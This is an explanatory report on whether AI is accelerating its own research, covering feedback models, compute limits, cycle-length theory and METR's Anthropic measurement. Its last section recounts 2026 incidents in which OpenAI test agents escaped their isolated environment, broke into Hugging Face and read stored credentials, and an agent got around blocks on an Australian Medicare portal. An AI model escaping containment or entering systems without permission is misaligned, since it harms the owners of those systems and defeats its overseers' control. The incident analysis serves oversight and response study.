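The figure for m comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. Models trained with ten times the computing power score about 15 points higher, which makes m about 6.5. This assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its computing power.

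With r at 1 and m at 6.5, b exceeds 1 if s is above 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. To see why, suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, which gains them 4.5 points. At slightly over 15 per cent a point, research effort roughly doubles, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last. A larger increase in effort would make the next doubling faster.

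### The 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on s, so they compared two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card, or safety report, of another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for the whole gain, each point raised productivity by 9 per cent (the sixteenth root of four is 1.09), which puts b at 0.56.

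The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of about 1.55-fold, with low confidence, which would be less than 3 per cent a point. The survey also measured only people's own work, which is just one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If a fourfold gain applies to only a third of research effort, the result is also about 3 per cent a point.

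However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful for research. If the gain per point started at zero and rose evenly, it would have reached 17 per cent by the sixteenth point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect s to be rising, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

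The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold, r would be about 2.1, and AI would need to raise research effort by only 7 per cent per point. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had risen 100-fold in six months.

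| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Feedback strength, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff 1.55 times as productive, not 4 times | 15 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.18 |
| The fourfold gain applies to a third of research effort | 15 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.19 |
| The gain per point rose evenly from zero | 15 per cent | 17 per cent at the latest point | 1.1 |
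| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7 per cent | 9 per cent | 1.2 |

Only the first row comes from the paper. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and their values fall on both sides of 1, so the calibration can't show that AI research is below the threshold. A sceptic and a believer could use the same public data to reach opposite conclusions.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate s, without a survey. An Epoch AI study from 2023 implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running them takes a share S of research spending, then s is between 0.15 · S and 0.3 · S. Even at the top of that range, companies would have to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared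 with spending on people and experiments. This estimate therefore supports the upper rows of the table more than the lower ones, although the 2023 study used models that are now very old.

There is more evidence that the feedback is strengthening than about how strong it is. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, the 2025 models made the better decision half the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. AI systems beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still often fail at complex debugging.

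### Why an acceleration might be short or narrow

If b rises above 1, it may not stay there, because AI could speed up some parts of research and leave others as they are. Suppose training a model takes two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the first. Reducing the first computation's compute by a factor of a thousand cuts the total by just under half, after which improving it further saves almost nothing. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at 50 per cent of the highest possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

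METR observed a stall of this kind when an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human competitors estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, so a different agent or set-up might do better.

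Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than was available. But researchers may have found mainly large-scale improvements because companies kept buying more chips and wanted algorithms that made good use of them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that work at small scale.

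A shortage of training data could have the same effect, and so could politics. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

An acceleration could also last but stay narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI need not be good at medicine or management. Algorithms are relatively easy to improve automatically because a computer can check whether a change made training faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect the same of much of mathematics and software development, while progress in fields without such checks could remain slow. They add that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far less data, which could quickly extend its progress to other fields.

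A narrow acceleration could still be a serious problem for people trying to respond. Hacking also has easily checked results, so it might improve at the faster pace while the institutions that deal with it do not.

### Does computing power limit automated research?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If a company's AI could do the work of a million researchers but its data centres stayed the same size, the AI might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Or it might design smaller experiments and choose better ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth.

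Their model is a version of Jones's equation in which research effort combines labour and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The last column below shows how research effort changes when labour grows 100-fold and computing power stays fixed, if the two start out equally important. In the middle row, w is labour's weight in research effort.

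| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ + φ > 1 | 30-fold, if σ is 2 |
| Exactly 1 | wλ + φ > 1 | 10-fold |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | just under twofold, if σ is 0.5 |

The condition in the last row is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for explosive growth without AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, software alone probably can't produce an explosion.

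Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

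They then repeated the analysis, this time measuring the input as the number of experiments a company can afford at close to full scale, because experiments have to grow with the leading models to remain informative. These experiments have become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

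Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of the models changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if that version describes research correctly. The second has a more basic weakness, because companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, so their research figures are the training figures divided by three. The second estimate therefore depends on how staff numbers moved with prices and contains no separate information about experiments.

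The one-third assumption is also shaky. It comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

AI companies could easily get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, computing power is already close to limiting progress.

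### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its internal work records on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, where Claude "leads" and a person supervises, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None was at AL5, but more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large portions of the task under close direction.

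The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months shows how the division of work between people and AI has changed, but it is weak evidence of how fast the work goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. When one step speeds up, the slower steps limit the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

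In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The futurist Ramez Naam used data from the same report in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that an explosion is not close. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year.

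Models handle much longer tasks on METR's benchmark. Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length measured on OpenAI's real research. He concedes that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain fully.

Naam's data are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up research. A researcher who has to correct an AI every 15 minutes may still finish a project much sooner than one who works without it.

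He also estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. It would have to be only 1.8 times stronger by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Replacing the fourfold productivity gain with Redwood's 1.55 raises that to 5.6 times, so much of the disagreement could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers today.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work as finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to tackling the hardest open problems in 2026, and he expects the same combination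 of persistence and easy discoveries to work in AI research too. The NanoGPT agent is a small counterexample, because it made the easy discoveries and then got stuck.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Naam's fourth argument was that AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up. That was reasonable in September, when the public could see only released models. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, with access to scores for unreleased models, and reported their findings in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years'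 worth of progress in one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

The measurement is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. An acceleration limited to such tasks could look like a general one. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

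In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. The staff put little effort into their answers, and making a person write code 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, and about 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

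Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster (reply quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project and it is not confident in this conclusion.

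### Doubling the pace below the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a different threshold from b = 1. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

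Whether it compounds depends on b. Suppose that a growing workforce and growing computing power would produce progress at a rate G without any help from AI. That progress makes AI more useful for research, which adds b · G to the rate. The additional progress adds b² · G, and so on. If b is below 1, the total settles at

G/(1 − b)

The arithmetic is the same as for Fermi's pile before it went critical, with b in place of k. If b is 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. The calibration's value of 0.56 makes it 2.3 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. Redwood's lower guess about productivity makes it only 1.2 times as fast, slightly below METR's range, so either that guess was too low or AI has become more useful since.

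METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of b from 0.23 to 0.67, if AI caused the whole speed-up and the pace has settled. The pace may not have settled, because each round of improvement takes time to affect the next. In that case, these values understate b, which could already be above 1.

The formula also shows that the pace can become hard to manage before b reaches 1. At b = 0.8, progress is five times as fast as it would be without feedback, and at b = 0.9 it is ten times as fast. If a risk grew in step with AI progress and had been doubling every four months, a tenfold speedup would make it double every 12 days. The longest delay at which continuous correction can work would shrink from 5.8 months to two and a half weeks.

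If Anthropic's pace levels off at about twice its earlier rate while its staff and computing power keep growing steadily, the feedback is below the threshold. If the pace keeps rising, the feedback is getting stronger or has already passed the threshold. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish these cases, and outsiders can track the outcome only if the company keeps publishing the data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research depends on patchy, voluntary releases of this kind.

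## Toby Ord's model: why the length of each cycle matters

For decades computers doubled in speed every few years, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose AI running on those computers took over the engineering that keeps the trend going. After one doubling the AI engineers would work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the total would be

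2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In an example Ord adapts from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Each doubling improves the computers by the same factor, and growth becomes infinite only because the doublings get shorter so quickly. The economists' growth models leave out the length of each cycle, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds it.

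Solomonoff's own model included the cost of computing, which he assumed halved every four years and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If people spent enough each year to match the whole human computer science community at the starting price, his equations reached infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5, less than five times as long as with full spending.

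Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought scientific capacity would very likely increase a hundredfold within the 11 years. To show what that would mean for people, he listed the major advances of the previous century, from relativity and cars to digital computers, and imagined them all arriving in a single year.

### Growth in steps

Let x be the capability of an AI, starting at 1, and suppose its yearly growth rate equals x. In continuous time, dx/dt = x², and the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after about eleven months and infinity after one year. It can reach infinity in a finite time because every tiny gain immediately starts to produce further gains.

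Now suppose that gains take effect only once a year:

next x = x + x²

Starting from 1, x grows to 2 after one year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four years. After ten years it has 209 digits. This is far faster than exponential growth, but x is finite on every date. Ord points out that x stays finite under any rule, however large the gain per cycle. Only a finite number of one-year cycles fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if cycles vary in length but are never shorter than some fixed minimum.

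People may fail to keep up even when each cycle is long. In the fifth year of this example, x jumps 1,800-fold in a single step. People would have a year between steps, but no intermediate system in which they could discover a problem while it was still small.

### Ord's theorem

If cycles can shrink without limit, singular growth becomes possible again. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles, and g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on the gains in capability. Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if

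- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … grows without bound.

If the cycle times add up without bound, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total. But if the cycle times have a finite total and the gains add up without bound, capability passes any given level after a finite number of cycles, all of which end before the total time is up. Capability therefore passes every level by the end of that time.

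Cycle times can shrink toward zero and still have an infinite total. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, because the third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total is finite.

Ord uses this to show how little the gain per cycle matters. One loop multiplies capability x by 2 to the power x in every cycle, but its growth is never singular because its nth cycle takes time 1/n. Another loop adds only 1/n to capability in its nth cycle, yet its growth is singular because that cycle takes time 1/n^1.01.

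People would much rather face the singular loop than the one that never reaches infinity. If both start at 1 and the first cycle takes a year, the non-singular loop reaches a 620-digit number in 25 months, while the singular loop reaches only about 70 after 50 years and infinity after a century. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to whether people have time to respond, which depends on the doubling time over the months and years in which they have to act.

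### Between exponential and singular growth

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already looked for the point at which growth becomes singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. Growth was exponential when computing power rose in proportion to knowledge but, to Moravec's surprise, singular when it rose with the square of knowledge.

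Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, came closer to the boundary. He started from plain exponential growth, dx/dt = x, and multiplied the right-hand side by 1 + ln x. Starting from 1, x passes 190 million after three units of time but never reaches infinity. When he squared the extra factor, x reaches infinity after one unit.

In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular needs a special formula of this kind. Ord thinks such a formula could arise if, for instance, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of others grew, but he admits that the range is narrow. If cycles have a minimum length, however, any loop whose growth rate keeps rising produces this kind of growth, which Ord regards as the default.

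### A floor on cycle length

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle length can get arbitrarily close to zero, because humans and AI alike need some minimum time to make an improvement and use it. Suppose capability doubles in every cycle, the first cycle takes six months, and each cycle is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. Without a minimum, the cycle times add up to 6/0.1, or 60 months, so capability would become infinite after 60 months.

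If no cycle can take less than one month, capability eventually settles into ordinary exponential growth. The seventeenth cycle takes 1.1 months and ends at month 50, and the next takes almost exactly one month. From then on, capability doubles every month. At month 60, when capability would have become infinite without this minimum, it is about 134 million times its starting level.

The table compares different floors. Capability doubles in each cycle, so the cycle length is also the doubling time. The last column applies the limit of 1.44 doubling times for continuous correction. That limit assumes smooth growth, so it is only a rough guide for a process that moves in steps.

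| Shortest possible cycle | When the loop reaches it | Capability by then | Longest workable response time from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 31 months | 128-fold | 4.3 months |
| One month | 50 months | 131,000-fold | 1.4 months |
| One week | 58 months | 2 billion-fold | 10 days |
| None | Infinity after 60 months | | None |

People who need three months to respond could keep up indefinitely if cycles never got shorter than three months, as long as they kept making the correction stronger. If cycles could shrink to one month, they would fall behind after 41 months. A minimum cycle length protects people only if it is long enough relative to their response time, so knowing that cycles can't shrink to zero isn't enough to show that people can keep up.

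### Four phases

If each cycle improves AI by a constant factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research and shortens the cycle, so the growth rate rises.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

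The worked case starts in the second phase and enters the third after 50 months. If capability means algorithmic efficiency, and software can improve by a factor of 10¹², as Forethought estimated, the ceiling is 40 doublings above the start and the third phase would last 23 months. With a lower ceiling, growth might level off before the cycle reached its minimum, in which case the third phase would not happen.

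Ord adds that the ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible. Progress might stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because some skills require training data that nobody has. It might also stop because of a weakness in the AI that started the process.

### Can the fast cycles do it alone?

AI research contains many feedback loops. The fastest loops improve the software around a model, such as the instructions and tools that let it work as an agent, and Ord estimates that each cycle takes seconds. Better pretraining methods take months to produce results. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, could take decades.

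The floor on cycle length would hardly matter if cycles lasting seconds were enough, but Ord doubts that the fast loops can sustain progress, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions and tools may improve them, but the underlying model stays the same, so the gains soon run out. Such a loop could complete any number of cycles, however quickly, and still fail his theorem's condition on gains.

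METR's NanoGPT agent stalled after making the easy improvements, which is consistent with this. But one agent is weak evidence, and each new model may give the fast loops more room for improvement.

Ord's objection also allows for a short burst. A loop with daily cycles could outpace a response that takes 30 days, even if the loop stalled on the thirty-first day. If Ord is right, the fast loops can't produce an unlimited explosion, but nobody has measured how far they could go before stalling.

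### How much retraining slows the process

The most obvious slow step is training a new model from scratch, which took about three months for a leading system in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the delay in two ways.

The simpler estimate assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Researchers can achieve this by using one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. Each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, compared with 13 per cent without retraining, and the whole acceleration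 takes about 20 per cent longer.

Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace doubled with every doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise the number of efficiency doublings needed to double the pace from one to two.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model that starts when AI takes over all the research. By then software is improving at about ten times the 2025 pace or faster. The table shows how long efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model.

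| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if training first takes 100 days | With retraining, if training first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The two estimates differ because the simpler one assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before they have done so. Retraining would therefore delay a sudden explosion more than a gradual one. This helps somewhat, because people would have had less time to prepare for a sudden one.

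Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take three months at the start. The exceptions would be extreme parameter values, or large gains that don't require a new model, such as more efficient ways to run an existing one. Eth and Davidson also think researchers could find ways around the training bottleneck.

Both estimates let the effective delay shrink without limit. By Ord's theorem, neither could reach infinity if training had a minimum length. In the spreadsheet, the AI trains continuously and improves along the way, so no research has to wait for a finished model. Forethought accepts that some other limit would stop real progress first, but a model with a minimum training time would show a longer delay in the last and fastest stretch, when people need it most.

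### Overlapping models and learning during use

AI companies start training new models before earlier ones are finished. Suppose training takes three months and a company begins a new run every month. It then has a new model every month, but each model contains only the ideas that researchers had when its run began. The generation time, from an idea to a model that can help find further ideas, is therefore at least three months. Pesce proposes counting the months between releases, which would give only one month. Researchers can shorten the generation time by adding new methods partway through a run, but only if those methods don't have to be there from the start.

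Overlap also makes the steps in Ord's model more like a smooth curve. A continuous equation can describe this by making the rate of progress depend on the AI's capability a fixed time earlier, and Ord notes that such an equation can't produce singular growth either. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove this for a delayed version of the economists' growth model. When r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, the number of digits in A is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With their illustrative r of 1.39 and a delay of six months, the number of digits would double about every 13 months, which would be hard to tell from an explosion for anyone living through it.

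An AI that learned while in use would change more, because it wouldn't have to wait for a training run. Its cycle would last only as long as it needed to gather experience, learn from it and apply the lesson to research. That might take days, which would put the shortest cycle near the one-week row of the earlier table. Developers would also have no finished version to test before it went into use, so their response could slow as the cycle got shorter.

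### What a limited record can show

Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Singular growth depends on all the later cycles, which nobody has observed. In the worked example, the first 50 months look the same whether the minimum cycle length is a month, a week or zero. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it could fall later. Ord suggests also looking at how the elasticity is changing and how much further cycles could shrink.

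Growth rates can also keep rising without growth being singular. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that and so on, it would never reach infinity, though it would grow about 310-fold in the first year.

Even telling acceleration from steady growth can take most of the available time. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting pace, and must decide whether the pace is constant or rising by a known amount. If each improvement is worth 10 per cent, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5 per cent. At the pace they use for illustration, that would take about 11 of the 17 months that growth takes on average to reach infinity in the model. With improvements of 1 per cent, the observer would need about 130 but would see them within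 seven months. Real observers have far less information, since they see model releases and benchmark scores rather than individual improvements. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts.

Whether AI is improving faster than exponentially may also depend on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Singular growth depends less on the scale, because a quantity that goes to infinity on one of these scales also does so on the other.

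Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. When an AI stops making mistakes, for example, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data.

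### A tenfold speed-up

Growth can be dangerous without reaching a singularity or even accelerating. Ord gives the example of a loop that makes AI research run ten times as fast as people could manage alone and then stays at that pace, so that each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about a twofold speedup over the company's own earlier pace.

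If research ran at ten times the human pace, a developer three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years' worth of human research, and rivals or regulators who relied on having comparable systems would find it much harder to keep up. If a safety problem took people two years to solve and AI didn't speed up that work too, the solution would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress, when companies had long since replaced the systems it was meant for.

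## How long people took to respond in the AI incidents of 2026

Ord's two-year safety problem is hypothetical, but several AI incidents in 2026 left dated records of real responses. In each, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) got past restrictions meant to keep them out of a computer system or off the internet. The records help show how long people took to notice the problem, trace it to a particular company's AI, tell others and stop it.

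People did not always take these steps in that order. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an attack a week before anyone worked out whose AI was behind it. An Australian government agency learned from the first email it opened whose AI was responsible, but took four more days to shut down the affected website.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without some of their usual safeguards, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with the test.

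According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents were active from 9 July until the afternoon of 13 July, by which time Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about 11 July, the day the agents first got data out of its production systems.

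Hugging Face used AI to respond this quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted security alerts and flagged the break-in, and AI agents reconstructed events from the logs in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models for the reconstruction, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

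When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't yet know which model had carried it out. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare records to identify it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

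OpenAI's report gives these dates for its side of the response:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the software server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the security test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
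| 6 July | A rebuilt server with tighter restrictions goes into use |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reports unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
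| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

After the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Few organisations would respond much faster on a Sunday, but during those hours the agents took control of a machine outside their test environment and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys.

An earlier delay did more harm. On 27 June, OpenAI noticed unusual activity within about a day of the agents taking over the server, and traced it to the right test. On-call staff then let the test continue, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during the 22 days before responders stopped it. Better detection would not have helped much, because the time was lost in understanding what the alert meant and deciding what to do. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier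 response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the server failed on 4 July.

The repair of 6 July also shows that a countermeasure can fail even when it arrives on time. OpenAI blocked the flaw it knew about, and the agents found another in just under two days. Similarly, Hugging Face's action on 13 July protected only Hugging Face, and the tests that had produced the attack continued at OpenAI for six more days.

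Stopping the tests took much less time than understanding them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July and had to correct parts of it, including the role of third parties. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page outside analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). Its researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

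OpenAI also took longer to make decisions about its wider training programme than to stop one test. On 18 August, 29 days after it traced the attack to its own agents, it announced a two-week pause in part of its model training. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, US Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October, a deadline 80 days after the attack ended. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless".

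### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around blocks on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

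| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency opens the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
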